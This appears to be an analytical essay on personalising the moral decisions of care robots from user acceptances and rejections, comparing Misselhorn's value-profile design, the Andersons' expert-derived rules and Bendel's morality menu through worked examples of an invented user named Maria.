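# Personalising machine moral decisions from what users accept and reject

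## What these systems decide and what a user's verdict tells them

Machine ethics is the study of how autonomous systems, from robots to advisory software, can behave ethically. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine Ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) defines the field similarly. Much of the work concerns systems that choose among morally different actions and either carry out the chosen action or recommend it to a person. Most of these systems apply the same standards to everyone. A smaller line of research aims to make them adapt to each user by learning from that user's verdicts, which are acceptances or rejections of decisions the system has made or proposed.

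The decisions are usually minor. Many examples come from care for older people at home, because a machine that helps someone all day often meets small conflicts between that person's health, independence and privacy. EthEl, a program by Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, reminds people to take their medicine and may alert a relative or a medical service if they don't. *Machine Ethics in Care* (Misselhorn, 2024) describes how it works. A doctor or nurse enters the time of the dose, the worst harm that could follow from missing it, the time at which that harm would probably begin, and the greatest benefit of taking it. Over time, the program recalculates whether reminding the person or alerting someone else has become the better choice. The timing therefore depends on the drug, whereas a simpler device would call the doctor after every third refusal regardless of what the drug was.

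The Andersons compare actions by scoring each one on each moral duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for strong fulfilment. Misselhorn works through the case of a patient who refuses an antibiotic on religious grounds, understands what that means, and risks only mild complications. If the nurse accepts the refusal, the action scores +2 on respect for autonomy, −1 on avoiding harm and −1 on doing good. If the nurse keeps trying to persuade the patient, the scores are −1, +1 and +1. With equal weights, persuasion scores higher, with a total of 1 against 0. If autonomy counts double, acceptance scores higher, with 2 against 0, even though the facts of the case are the same. A value weight is a number for how much one value counts against the others, and a user's value profile is the full set of weights that a system attributes to that user.

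The source of the weights therefore matters a great deal. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018), in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, derive them from dilemmas on which ethicists agree about both the relevant features and the right action. These cases yield a principle for balancing the same features in other cases. They argue that people agree more readily on how machines ought to treat us than on how we ought to treat one another. Misselhorn reports an earlier test in which a program derived a principle from four case profiles, and the principle matched the experts' judgement on the other fourteen. The Andersons also put a principle of this sort into Nao, a toddler-sized commercial robot. According to UConn Today, a University of Connecticut news outlet, Nao used it to work out how often to remind patients and when to tell an overseer such as a doctor.

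### Why fit the weights to one person

Misselhorn objects that the resulting rule, however well derived, treats every patient alike. A patient who fears collapsing alone may welcome a robot that intervenes often, while one who prizes independence will find it a nuisance. The objection rests on an argument by the philosopher John Rawls that reasonable people can weigh the same evidence differently, partly because they draw on a whole life's experience in weighing it. Misselhorn concludes that people have a moral right to make their own moral decisions, and that this right has special force in care, where the consequences fall mainly on the person receiving it. On this view, it is paternalistic for experts alone to set the weights, and still paternalistic if they add public opinion, because the majority would then be helping to decide for the patient.

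Another, more practical reason is that people weigh things differently at different ages, as Misselhorn (2019) points out in *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot*. Younger designers are therefore badly placed to guess what matters at eighty, and eighty-year-olds differ among themselves. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025), which reviews work on fitting language models to individual users, warns that one central set of objectives may impose the model makers' values on everyone, though it supports keeping universal ethical boundaries.

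These arguments weaken the case for relying on experts more than they show that a machine can learn a user's values. The Andersons can also reply that a principle derived from agreed cases offers a justification for what the robot did, while a personal profile only records what this user tends to choose. That reply is persuasive where the harm is grave and the agreement real, but weak for everyday matters on which sensible people differ, such as how soon to speak up after a missed pill. In Misselhorn's design, interviews with older people and discussion with ethicists settle which values the system recognises. Each user then sets how much each value counts by choosing among described scenarios and judging the system's later decisions. The design is for people who are physically frail but mentally unimpaired and live at home, and neither of her papers reports a working system.

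*Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 48 systems and treated user feedback as valuable to an ethical system whatever moral theory it follows. Both a program that follows rules and one that adds up consequences can prompt the user to say whether the output was the best available. Fewer than 17% of the systems, or about eight, offered this option, and almost all of them assumed that the user could not influence the output. The newest systems in the survey date from 2018. Vishwanath and colleagues note that reviews of work from before 2020 tend to leave out agents that learn by reward and punishment, so the survey may understate how many systems learn.

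### Two ways to learn from a verdict

A system can keep an accepted decision as an example to follow, or it can treat the user's verdict as evidence of how much weight they give each value.

Keeping examples is the business of case-based reasoning. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, gave the method its classic form, a cycle of four steps. A case, for present purposes, is a recorded situation with its relevant features, the decision taken and the verdict on it, and the collection of cases is the case base. Faced with a new situation, the system goes round the cycle:

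1. Retrieve: find the stored cases most similar to the new one.
2. Reuse: take over their solution, adapted where the new situation differs.
3. Revise: evaluate the result and correct it, perhaps with a person's help.
4. Retain: decide whether the new case is worth adding to the case base.

A stored case that decides a later, similar one is a precedent. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* illustrates the cycle with a help desk. A caller describes a computer problem, the system finds the closest earlier problem, adjusts the advice to the caller's software and printer model, and stores the solution if it works. To find the closest case, the system can compare situations feature by feature, square the differences, multiply each by a weight for that feature and add them up. (These feature weights measure how much, say, the time of day matters to the likeness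 of two situations. They are not value weights, and a designer who confuses the two will get odd results.)

Applying the method to moral decisions instead of printers changes the revise step. Checking whether a printer prints is a simple test, but no such test shows whether the robot was right to speak up, so the method has to use the user's verdict instead.

Machine ethics has used case-based reasoning before, though not to learn from one user's verdicts. Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Machine Ethics*, describe two early programs. Truth-Teller compared pairs of dilemmas about whether to tell the truth, and SIROCCO retrieved past cases and professional codes relevant to a problem in engineering ethics. Both left the moral conclusion to the reader. Zhong and colleagues call the approach "noticeably outdated", because machine learning also works from examples and seems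 to scale better. Scale matters less for a system that serves one person and will see a few dozen verdicts a month. Such a system can also show the user a precedent as the reason for what it did.

Preference learning instead estimates what a person prefers, here the value weights, from that person's choices. The usual procedure is to present people with cases, record which option they pick and fit a model that reproduces those choices. According to *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), a system that assists one individual is meant to reflect that person's own moral preferences, so its success depends on eliciting them accurately. The paper questions whether the standard assumptions about preferences hold in moral matters.

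There is some evidence that a few of a person's choices can help predict others. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) fitted simple models to 20 decisions from each person about which patient should receive a donated kidney. A decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of questions, then predicted that person's other decisions with about 77% accuracy, and a small neural network with about 82%. Accuracy fell to 71% and 76% in the setting that allowed for indecision. Large language models given the same 20 examples in their prompts improved little or not at all. Even the neural network got more than one decision in six wrong, on test cases built just like the training cases. Accurate predictions also don't prove that the person was adding up weighted values, because neither a decision tree nor a neural network has to work that way.

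### Maria and the missed pill

In an invented example, Maria lives alone with a home-care robot, which finds one morning that she has missed a heart pill. The robot can wait, remind her aloud now, or notify her daughter. It scores each option from 0 to 1 on three values, where 1 means the option serves the value fully. It then multiplies each score by Maria's weight for that value (0.5 for health, 0.3 for autonomy, 0.2 for privacy) and adds the results for each option.

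| Option | Health (0.5) | Autonomy (0.3) | Privacy (0.2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| Remind her aloud now | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.63 |
| Notify her daughter | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.53 |

The reminder has the highest total, so the robot reminds her. Real systems have used cruder versions of this sum. Zhong and colleagues describe a home service robot that scored each possible action from −5 to 5 under each of Isaac Asimov's three fictional laws of robotics, added the three scores and chose the action with the highest total. The sum had no weights for a user to adjust.

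Suppose Maria accepts the reminder. A case-based system now has a candidate precedent: missed heart pill, Maria at home, reminder given, accepted. A preference learner instead gets a constraint on her real weights for health, autonomy and privacy (h, a and p), which the robot does not know. If her acceptance means that she ranks the reminder at least as high as waiting, then 0.6h + 0.5a + 0.9p ≥ 0.2h + 0.9a + 0.9p. Privacy cancels out because both options score the same on it, leaving h ≥ a, which means that health matters to her at least as much as autonomy.

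The comparison with notifying the daughter gives a second condition. Notifying her would add 0.3 on health but lose 0.3 on autonomy and 0.8 on privacy. If the user accepts the system's decision, 0.3h is therefore no more than 0.3a + 0.8p, which means that the health benefit of the daughter's help does not outweigh the loss of autonomy and privacy.

These two conditions narrow down Maria's weights but don't determine them. If the three weights must sum to 1, the conditions rule out a little under two thirds of the possible combinations. In the remaining combinations, the weight on health can be anywhere from 0 to about 0.73. Maria would accept the reminder if her weights were 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, but also if they were 0.35, 0.05 and 0.6, which would mean she cares mostly about privacy. To tell these two possibilities apart, the robot needs a different case, such as a discreet text to the daughter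 that scores 0.6 on privacy, with the other scores unchanged. Maria would prefer the text if she had the first set of weights, but would still prefer the reminder if she had the second. A preference learner therefore works with a series of verdicts and adjusts its estimate after each.

The inference also assumes that the scores are accurate and that Maria had all three options in mind. She may find a voice from the corner of the kitchen far more intrusive than its score of 0.5 implies. And if it never occurred to her that the robot might contact her daughter, her "fine" is not evidence of how she would feel about that. A rejection is even vaguer, because it does not show which of the other options she wanted.

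### Preference, considered value and rightness

Even when the scores are right and the options are clear, Maria's acceptance of the announcement about her heart pill can mean different things. She may simply not have minded it that morning, though it might have mortified her with guests at the table. Or she may believe that staying well is worth an interruption, and would still believe it after her doctor had explained what a missed dose does and she had slept on it. Lasting, informed agreement of this kind is endorsement, and it expresses a considered value. Whether a machine is right to interrupt a competent adult over one pill is a separate question, and Maria can be wrong about it.

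A robot that mistakes its user's passing preference for a considered value will treat what she wanted on one quiet morning as a precedent, and embarrass her in front of guests. If it mistakes her considered value for what is right, it will treat her dislike of calls to her daughter as decisive, even when the daughter is driving over because nobody is answering the phone.

Misselhorn wants a system that treats people by moral standards they endorse on reflection, not "a mere preference maximizer". But such a system learns from choices, and choices can mislead even when they are sincere and consistent. Her 2019 paper raises the problem of adaptive preferences, which hardship or oppression has deformed. Some old people, for example, come to believe that they are useless to society and do not deserve certain treatments. If Maria refused every offer of help for that reason, her verdicts would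 be consistent, and a preference learner would accurately record a low weight on health. Misselhorn's remedy is to discuss such preferences with older people in interviews and focus groups when designers choose the values. That may well produce a better list of values, but it cannot detect distortion in one user's later verdicts.

The system can learn even less from a user's verdicts about whether a decision is right. Zhong and colleagues distinguish normative ethics, which proposes standards for how to act, from descriptive ethics, which records how people judge. Maria's verdicts are descriptive, and they cover only one person. Verdicts from more people would still be descriptive. Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that a century and a half ago much of the world broadly agreed that slavery was acceptable. Rawls's point about reasonable disagreement does not remove the question of what is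 right either, since he did not think it meant that moral questions have no right answers.

How much the gap matters depends on who bears the consequences. When Maria accepts some risk to her own heart to be left in peace, her considered view largely settles what the robot should do, because the risk is hers. Misselhorn refuses to extend the idea to self-driving cars because their decisions affect pedestrians and other drivers, who never chose the owner's values. She thinks it would be wrong to let the owner's profile govern how the car treats them.

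## Setting the values, the fixed limits and the starting profile

Maria's robot could weigh health against privacy only because someone had put both on its list of values. Someone also has to decide which weights Maria may change, what she may never change, and what the weights should be before she has accepted or rejected anything.

Misselhorn proposes a care system that she calls a moral avatar, meaning a representation or extension of the user's moral character. The system adapts to its user, but she does not want it to learn everything from examples, as a neural network trained on people's moral judgements would. Its behaviour would then be hard to predict or explain, and its users might be at risk.

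### From a list of capabilities to a starting profile

The list of values starts from Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen's capabilities approach, a theory of what people need to flourish and are morally entitled to. These capabilities include life, bodily health and integrity, the use of one's mind and senses, and the chance to form one's own idea of a good life. Misselhorn calls them all "values" for simplicity, and she likes the approach for its breadth. She contrasts it with the Utilibot, a proposed household robot that would promote its user's health by constantly tracking pulse, blood pressure and much else. Because the Utilibot counts only wellbeing, it cannot take proper account of privacy. She also finds the Andersons' three duties (respecting autonomy, avoiding harm and doing good) too coarse, because they do not separate physical health from mental wellbeing and it is unclear where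 dignity, company or play would fit.

A value such as "bodily integrity" is still too abstract to determine whether a robot should follow someone into the bathroom. The designers therefore hold interviews or focus groups with older people to find out what each value means to them in everyday care.

Then the designers write scenarios in which the values conflict. These cover, for example, how often and how obtrusively the robot should intervene when the user is not moving, and whether it should monitor her medical state all the time and report it to a hospital. People who worry about their health may welcome both the interventions and the monitoring, while someone who cares more about privacy may not even want the robot connected to the internet. In a training phase, the system presents such scenarios, most simply as text, and the user picks an option in each. The system infers from her choices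 how she ranks the values, and it applies this starting profile to new situations.

A ranking alone would not be enough to set the weights, though. Suppose Maria's answers show that she puts health first, autonomy second and privacy third. Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 fit that ranking, and with them the robot reminds her about the missed heart pill. Weights of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05 also fit, but with them the robot notifies her daughter, which scores about 0.76 compared with 0.60 for the reminder. The scenarios therefore have to show how much of one value she would give up for another, perhaps by making the intrusion a little worse each time until she changes her answer.

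The wording of a scenario may matter too. Misselhorn (2019) reports a reviewer's point that people might judge a scenario differently when it involves them than when it involves somebody else, and she leaves this as an open empirical question. If they do, a designer who writes "you have fallen" will get a different profile of Maria from one who writes "an elderly woman has fallen". Profiles can also vary because some people answer the same case differently on different days.

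Maria answers questions about scenarios instead of having the robot infer her profile from her behaviour. Answering them exercises her own moral judgement, and a system that inferred her profile would have to collect data that she may want to keep private. Misselhorn admits, however, that the scenarios are cumbersome.

After the training phase, the system keeps adjusting the profile as the user judges its decisions, and she can override any decision at any point. It also monitors itself, reports whether it is working correctly, and turns itself off if there is a serious safety problem. The override matters because even an adaptive system can get the profile wrong, and the user may not be able to see how it reached a decision. An override cannot always undo what the system has done. Maria can stop a reminder halfway through, for example, but she cannot take back a message that her daughter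 has already read.

The design has not been put into practice. In 2019 Misselhorn wrote that nobody had yet implemented such an approach, and her 2024 paper reports no results from interviews, scenarios or trial users.

### Does an avatar protect autonomy?

Misselhorn's main argument for the design is that it lets people who need care live at home by their own values. One objection is that handing moral decisions to a machine gives up some of the autonomy it is meant to protect. Misselhorn replies that the avatar acts in situations where users cannot decide for themselves, so it does not take over decisions they would otherwise have made. A robot under the user's remote control would leave every decision to the user, so it could not remind them of a pill they were about to forget. Misselhorn adds that an avatar might protect autonomy even better than relatives or human carers, who can be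 tempted to impose their own moral views.

The reply works for the forgotten pill, but less well for the many small decisions a robot makes while its user is in the same room and able to decide, such as whether to interrupt her phone call. Only a trial could show whether people would feel more in charge of their lives with an avatar.

Misselhorn considers a more basic objection from the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, that autonomy is the wrong guiding value for care because every care relationship involves dependence and vulnerability. On this view, old people who are keen to keep their independence have misunderstood what matters. She finds this patronising, and she is right if it means refusing to count their wish as a moral claim at all. But the objection gives designers a reason to include company and closeness in the list of values, because users cannot give weight to a value that is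 missing from it.

### Learning a rule from ethicists

Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, worry about the freedom that Misselhorn wants to give the user. They start from the philosopher W. D. Ross's view that we have several duties, each binding unless a stronger one outweighs it. Ross left people to settle conflicts between duties by intuition. Anderson et al. argue that this lets anyone rationalise doing what they feel like doing, by calling whichever duty supports it the most important. They would rather learn a rule from cases on which ethicists agree.

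MedEthEx, the program that matched the experts on fourteen cases after learning from four, deals with one dilemma. A competent adult refuses a treatment, and the health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The program's answer depends on how much harm the refusal risks (none, some or severe), how much benefit the patient would miss (none, some or a great deal), and whether the patient's decision is fully autonomous. A decision is fully autonomous if the patient understands the facts sufficiently and is sufficiently free of outside pressure and of inner constraints such as pain or irrational fear. Three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy make 18 possible cases, and the program learned from these four.

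| What the patient refuses, and why | At stake | Fully autonomous? | Ethicists' answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| An antibiotic, because of long-standing religious beliefs | Probable death | Yes | Accept |
| Relief for the symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours about the drug | A little comfort | No | Accept |
| Chemotherapy, because he has convinced himself that he has no cancer | A few more months, relatively free of pain | No | Try again |
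| Safe surgery on a large facial growth, because he is resigned to being an outcast | A vastly better life | No | Try again |

Under the rule it learned, a health worker should try again only if the patient's refusal is not fully autonomous and would cause some harm or a great loss of benefit. The worker should always accept a fully autonomous refusal, even if the patient will probably die as a result. Expert rules are therefore not necessarily paternalistic. This one treats every patient alike, but it defers to the patient more than many relatives would.

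A weighted sum may also be unable to reproduce the rule. Anderson and colleagues judge that simple weights on the duties are not expressive enough, and two of the training cases show why. Let h, b and a be the weights on avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy. On the program's scales, accepting the religious refusal gains 3 on autonomy and loses 4 on each of the other two duties, so acceptance wins only if 3a > 4h + 4b. Trying again to persuade the chemotherapy patient gains 2 on harm and 2 on benefit but loses 2 on autonomy, so it wins only if h + b > a. Multiplying the second condition by four gives 4h + 4b > 4a, so meeting both conditions would require 3a > 4a, which is impossible for any positive weight.

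A robot that used those scores in a sum like Maria's could never match all 18 of the ethicists' answers, however many verdicts it collected, partly because of the scale of the scores. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal gained 7 on autonomy instead of 3, weights of 1.1 for harm, 0.6 for benefit and 1 for autonomy would reproduce every answer. So whoever sets the initial scores also determines which moral views the weights can represent.

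MedEthEx is weak evidence of what ethicists think, because its correct answers came from a book by Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the project's own ethicist, whose views the paper describes as reflecting a general consensus. The program showed that a short rule can capture their views on one narrow dilemma.

### How GenEth finds the values

MedEthEx started with a list of duties and a scale for each. GenEth, a later program, builds the list and the scales from scratch in a dialogue with an ethicist. In *GENETH*, Anderson and Anderson work through a case very close to Maria's, in which a patient refuses a pill and a reminder system must decide whether to notify an overseer.

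The ethicist first enters a case in which the patient will be harmed without the pill, so notifying is right, and GenEth infers a duty to minimise harm. In the second case the pill would only make the patient a little more comfortable, and the ethicist prefers not to notify. No feature listed so far favours not notifying, so GenEth prompts for a new one and the ethicist supplies respect for autonomy. In the third case the pill has a large benefit, and notifying is right again. This case has the same scores as the second but the opposite answer, so the ethicist removes the contradiction by giving benefit a wider scale. GenEth has now derived a rule equivalent to the one from MedEthEx for this dilemma.

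The last case is a new one, in which the patient fails to respond rather than refusing the pill. According to the existing scores, the overseer should not be notified, but the ethicist wants the overseer to know. This contradiction shows that the list of duties is incomplete, so the program adds a duty to maintain interaction with the patient. A personal system could use the same check. If Maria gives opposite verdicts on two cases with identical scores, it may be because she cares about something that isn't on the list.

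Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, then compared the program's answers with those of five ethicists on 28 questions about medication reminders, refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists agreed with the program on 123 of 140 answers, or 88%, and a majority agreed with it on every question. One of the five, the project's own ethicist, agreed every time, and without that person the figure is 95 of 112, or about 85%. About 60% of the questions came from the program's training cases, which also made the test easier. The ethicists disagreed with the program most about refused treatment, where one would expect a patient's own values to matter most.

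Anderson and Anderson hold that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree about what is right. In *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, they consider it unwise to let autonomous systems work at all in a domain without a consensus. This policy is sensible for withdrawing treatment but harder to follow in Maria's kitchen, because a robot that won't decide how soon to mention a missed pill in effect keeps quiet about it.

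The same paper includes an imagined scene in a home for older people that shows what its approach can and cannot adapt to. A robot reminds a resident in mid-conversation to take a pill that would make him more comfortable. He puts it off, and the robot accepts this. Later, the doctor's instructions indicate that he will soon be in a lot of pain without the pill. He ignores a second reminder, and the robot tells a nurse. The robot's response changes with the medical facts, but not with whether this resident minds pain less than fuss.

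Experts still help to choose the values in newer work. For *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*, Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025) reviewed concerns about robots in healthcare, education and private homes, then consulted two focus groups of experts in technology ethics.

### Setting the rules by hand

Oliver Bendel, a machine ethicist at the School of Business FHNW in Switzerland, takes nearly the opposite approach. *The morality menu project* (Bendel, 2020) presents a menu with which owners or users copy their own moral preferences onto a machine. The menu lists rules of behaviour, and the user switches each one on or off with a slider.

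The menu has been built, unlike the avatar. *The CARE-MOMO Project* (2022), an account of work by Bendel and Marc Heimann, traces it to an idea in 2018, with sketches for an animal-friendly robot vacuum cleaner and a telephone assistant. Three students later gave a chatbot called MOBO a menu of nine rules. The settings determine whether MOBO gives compliments, whether its answers are prejudiced, and whether it threatens the person it is talking to. In 2022 Heimann developed a prototype menu with sliders in three categories for Lio, a care robot made by F&P Robotics. Another student, Simon Giller, designed a file format for such moral rules so that people could transfer them to autonomous systems.

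According to *A CARE-MOMO for Lio* (2022), the sliders support the patient's autonomy and ensure their wellbeing. The claim about autonomy is plausible, because the patient can see and change each setting without waiting for the robot to infer anything. Establishing the claim about wellbeing would require trials of the prototype with patients.

The sliders only turn rules on or off, so they do not show how much a rule matters or which one should give way in a conflict. Suppose Maria turns on "remind me about my pills" and "do not interrupt when I have guests". If a pill falls due during dinner with guests, the robot has no way to choose between the two instructions. Misselhorn's scenarios present the user with this kind of conflict in advance. A menu could let Maria rank the rules, but she would then need to foresee the conflicts herself, which is a lot to ask of someone setting up a new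 appliance.

### Who should have authority over the values

MOBO has a switch for threats, which is odd. The switch does no harm in a student project, and it shows that offering a menu of moral settings is itself a moral choice. Even when users control the settings, the designers still decide which behaviours are on the menu.

Misselhorn adds to the argument from reasonable disagreement by asking how many experts should go through the dialogue with a program like GenEth, and what distinguishes an expert in ethics from an ordinary thoughtful person. Knowing more arguments does not obviously entitle an expert to decide how another adult should live with her own heart condition.

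But users are flawed judges too. Misselhorn describes Jeremy, an early program by the Andersons and Chris Armen that adds up the pleasure and suffering an action would cause. The user supplies the estimates, and someone who expects to gain from an action may well underestimate how much it will hurt others. The total can therefore be biased even though the arithmetic is impartial. A value profile has the same weakness when Maria's verdicts concern other people. Some preferences are also plainly bad, and Misselhorn agrees that a care system should ignore a user's wish to offend or injure people or animals, even if fulfilling it would make the user happier.

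Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, discuss artificial moral assistants, systems meant to help people think through moral problems. In some proposals, the user supplies the principles and the assistant works out which action fits them best. Galatolo and colleagues argue that such an assistant risks becoming an echo chamber, because it holds people to principles they already accept, whether or not those principles are acceptable. For example, someone might supply the principle of causing as much suffering as possible. Defenders of such assistants therefore allow some limits, but setting a limit means taking a stand on what is right, so the system faces the same disagreement that deferring to the user was supposed to avoid.

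They therefore require the assistant to work from values set in advance. These values are abstract, like loyalty or fairness, so the assistant has to derive from each one a precept that fits the situation before judging the available actions against that precept. To allow for cultural differences, the values should come from the "relevant moral authorities".

The complaint about echo chambers matters little for Maria's robot. An assistant meant to improve someone's moral thinking fails if it only repeats their views, but a robot does its job if it interrupts Maria about as often as she thinks right. The argument about limits still applies fully, because a designer who rules out some preferences has taken a moral position and ought to defend it as one.

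The proposed remedy does not settle the question of authority either, because someone must still say who the relevant authorities are. Abstract values also leave a great deal for the machine to interpret. When Galatolo and colleagues tested open language models, the highest agreement with human judgements was 42% on how convincingly a precept followed from a value, and 71% on whether an argument about an action and a precept was correct. The comparison is rough, because people rated the derivations on a scale with several options but marked the other arguments as right or wrong. The models are also no longer recent. Still, telling a user that her robot respects fairness gives her little information unless she also knows how it interprets fairness.

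The most defensible arrangement divides authority between the user and a group of ethicists and older people. The group can draw up the list of values, as in Misselhorn's design, and set limits where the harm would be grave or would fall on others. The user then decides how much each value counts when the consequences are mainly hers. The point where her authority ends still has to be defined, and a risk to life is a good place to start.

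### A limit that no weights can remove

Suppose Maria has kept rejecting interruptions for months. In her profile, the robot has lowered the weight on health from 0.5 to 0.3 and raised autonomy to 0.4 and privacy to 0.3. One evening she collapses, does not answer, and is breathing irregularly. The robot scores two options.

| Option | Health | Autonomy | Privacy | Total with first weights | Total with new weights |
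|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| Call an ambulance | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.41 |

With her first weights the robot would have called an ambulance, but it now waits, even though she only ever rejected reminders and questions. On these scores, the robot waits whenever her weight on health is below about 0.41, no matter how the rest is split between autonomy and privacy. Even one of the profiles that fitted her acceptance of the pill reminder, with 0.35 on health, 0.05 on autonomy and 0.6 on privacy, would make the robot wait and leave her on the floor.

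A designer could start with a very large weight on health, but the robot would then nag Maria about her vitamins, and enough rejections could still reduce the weight. With a fixed limit, the robot instead checks whether a life is in danger before adding anything up. If so, it rules out every option that does not include calling for help, such as waiting, and compares the totals of the rest. Since the weights only affect the choice between the remaining options, no change in them can bring waiting back. They still affect whether the robot calls only the ambulance or Maria's daughter as well.

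A limit like this has to be narrow, or it becomes the paternalism that Misselhorn objects to. In the first MedEthEx training case, the right answer was to accept a refusal that would probably end in death. Calling for help is compatible with accepting a refusal, because it forces no treatment on Maria and brings a person to whom she can say no. If she comes round and tells the robot to cancel the call, it could put her through to the emergency service so that she can explain. Her override would then take effect this time, but the robot would not treat it as a reason to stay silent next time. If she does not respond, there is no present refusal to respect, and the ethicist working with GenEth likewise wanted an overseer to know about a patient who did not respond. A written refusal of resuscitation is harder to handle, but the robot could pass it on to the ambulance crew, who are better placed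 to judge whether it applies.

The limit also works only as well as the test for danger. If the sensors mistake every nap for a collapse, strangers will come to Maria's door each week, and she may well unplug the robot. If the alarm requires certainty, help will come too late. Setting the alarm threshold therefore also involves a value judgement, and a designer who lets a slider or a learning procedure lower it without restriction has made the limit adjustable.

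### Relatives, nurses and guests

Maria's weight on privacy represents how much she minds being watched. A camera in the living room also records the nurse who visits on Tuesdays, but the weight contains no information about the nurse.

Misselhorn leaves the values of relatives and carers out of the profile because she thinks the person who needs care should choose the values that govern it, as long as that person can make fundamental decisions about her life. But Misselhorn also holds that moral decisions must be justified by considering the concerns of everyone they affect, including relatives and carers. The two positions are compatible if the people affected are entitled to have their concerns considered but not to shape the user's profile. The nurse's privacy can then count against filming her even if Maria gives privacy a weight of zero.

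When people disagree, it helps to ask whose interests each part of the decision affects. Say the daughter wants to hear about every missed pill and Maria wants her to hear about none. Maria's verdict should decide, because she is competent, the pills are hers and the information is about her body. The daughter should decide whether the robot may ring her at three in the morning about something minor. The nurse may object to being filmed, and a guest who has never seen the robot before should be able to object without finding a settings menu. None of these verdicts applies to a danger to life, because the fixed limit covers it.

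Every stored case has to record who gave the verdict. If the robot adjusts Maria's weights whenever the daughter rejects a decision, Maria's profile will gradually become a mixture of two people and represent neither. The robot can still take the daughter's objection into account as a fact about how the decision affects her.

This scheme does not cover people with cognitive impairment or care homes, both of which Misselhorn excludes. If Maria develops dementia, she may no longer be able to give informed verdicts. Her old profile would be some evidence of what she wanted, but somebody with proper authority would have to decide how far to rely on it. In a care home, a single robot might serve two residents who both need help, and go first to whichever visit has the higher weighted total. A resident with a weight of 0.8 on health would then tend to get help before a neighbour with a weight of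 0.3, even if the neighbour's need were somewhat greater. Personal profiles cannot settle competing claims fairly, because each one measures importance on its owner's scale. Misselhorn suggests that responsibility for many people might be a reason to give each of them a robot of their own. Residents who have to share one need a common rule for deciding who comes first, and the case for the Andersons' search for principles that people can agree on is stronger there.

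## Deciding when to act and when to ask the user

When Maria's values conflict and no fixed limit applies, her robot can add up weighted scores or ask her. If it always asked, it would rarely misjudge what she wants, but it would be of little use. Rémy Chaput makes this point about home energy in a chapter of his doctoral thesis, *Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences*. People automate tasks to avoid doing them, and a system that asks for the right decision at every step leaves them with the work.

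Some decisions can't wait for the user's answer. Chaput's example is a conflict at three in the morning, when nobody wants to get up and settle it. He suggests that the system take a default action, such as the one with the best average score, and list the conflict for the user to deal with later. But choosing the default is also a moral decision. Keeping quiet about a missed pill until Maria answers may be harmless for an hour but dangerous by evening. A robot with EthEl's estimate of when harm would begin could use that time as the deadline for her answer.

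Asking about an action can also carry it out. A robot that asks "Shall I remind you about your heart pill?" has already reminded the user, so waiting is no longer an option. It would have to ask at another time, perhaps the evening before, or give the reminder and ask afterwards whether it was right to speak. By contrast, it can ask the user whether to notify her daughter without notifying the daughter.

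### Three triggers for a question

The simplest trigger for asking the user is a small margin between the scores of the two best options. On the morning of the missed pill, the reminder scored 0.63 and waiting scored 0.55, a margin of 0.08. A robot set to ask whenever the margin is below 0.10 would ask the user in this case.

A second rule is to ask when the case base holds no sufficiently similar precedent, however similarity is measured. A third is to ask when the values conflict so badly that no option reaches the minimum score for every value, which is 0.5 in the table below. The table applies all three rules to four situations. In the third situation, guests would overhear the reminder, so its privacy score drops from 0.9 to 0.3. The fourth is the evening of Maria's collapse, after months of rejections have lowered her weight on health.

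| Situation | Margin below 0.10? | No similar precedent? | No option satisfies every value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First missed heart pill | Ask (0.08) | Ask | Act: the reminder scores at least 0.5 on each |
| The same a week later, after she accepted the reminder | Ask (0.08, if the weights have not changed) | Act | Act |
| Missed heart pill with guests at the table | Ask (0.02) | Ask | Ask |
| Collapse, with the lowered weight on health | Act (0.22, in favour of waiting) | Ask | Ask |

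Used alone, the margin rule would make the robot ask about the same pill every week until the weights changed. It also fails in the last row, where the robot is most badly wrong. A wide margin shows that the current weights clearly favour one option, but those weights may be wrong. The other two rules trigger a question in that row, but Maria is in no condition to answer it. The robot therefore has to check the fixed limits before it applies any of these rules.

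### What a lower cut-off saves and risks

Suppose the robot makes 60 such decisions a month, with margins spread evenly between 0 and 0.30. With a cut-off of 0.10, it would ask the user about 20 of them. Lowering the cut-off to 0.05 would reduce that to 10, and the robot would decide the other ten alone, including the first missed pill, which has a margin of 0.08.

The risk depends on how far the robot's totals are from Maria's real views. If the errors in the margin follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.08, there is about a 16% chance that she would have preferred waiting to the reminder. The robot would pick the wrong one of its two best options in about two of the ten decisions. Such errors are easy to make. If a voice from the corner of the kitchen should score 0.2 on autonomy instead of 0.5, the reminder's total falls to 0.54, just below waiting.

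Asking ten fewer questions is worth two unwelcome decisions if the robot's only mistake is to speak when it should have kept quiet. The trade is worse if the robot sends messages to the daughter, because nobody can take them back. The cut-off should therefore depend on how much harm a mistake would do, perhaps 0.05 for a spoken reminder and 0.15 for anything that tells another person about Maria's health.

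Asking Maria about close calls is useful in the first weeks, when the robot doesn't yet know her weights well. If it measures a margin of 0.08 between two options, the real difference may be several times as large. Once the robot knows her weights well, it has little reason to ask, because two options that look close really are almost equally good by her own standards, and she loses little whichever one it takes.

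### How an average hides a conflict

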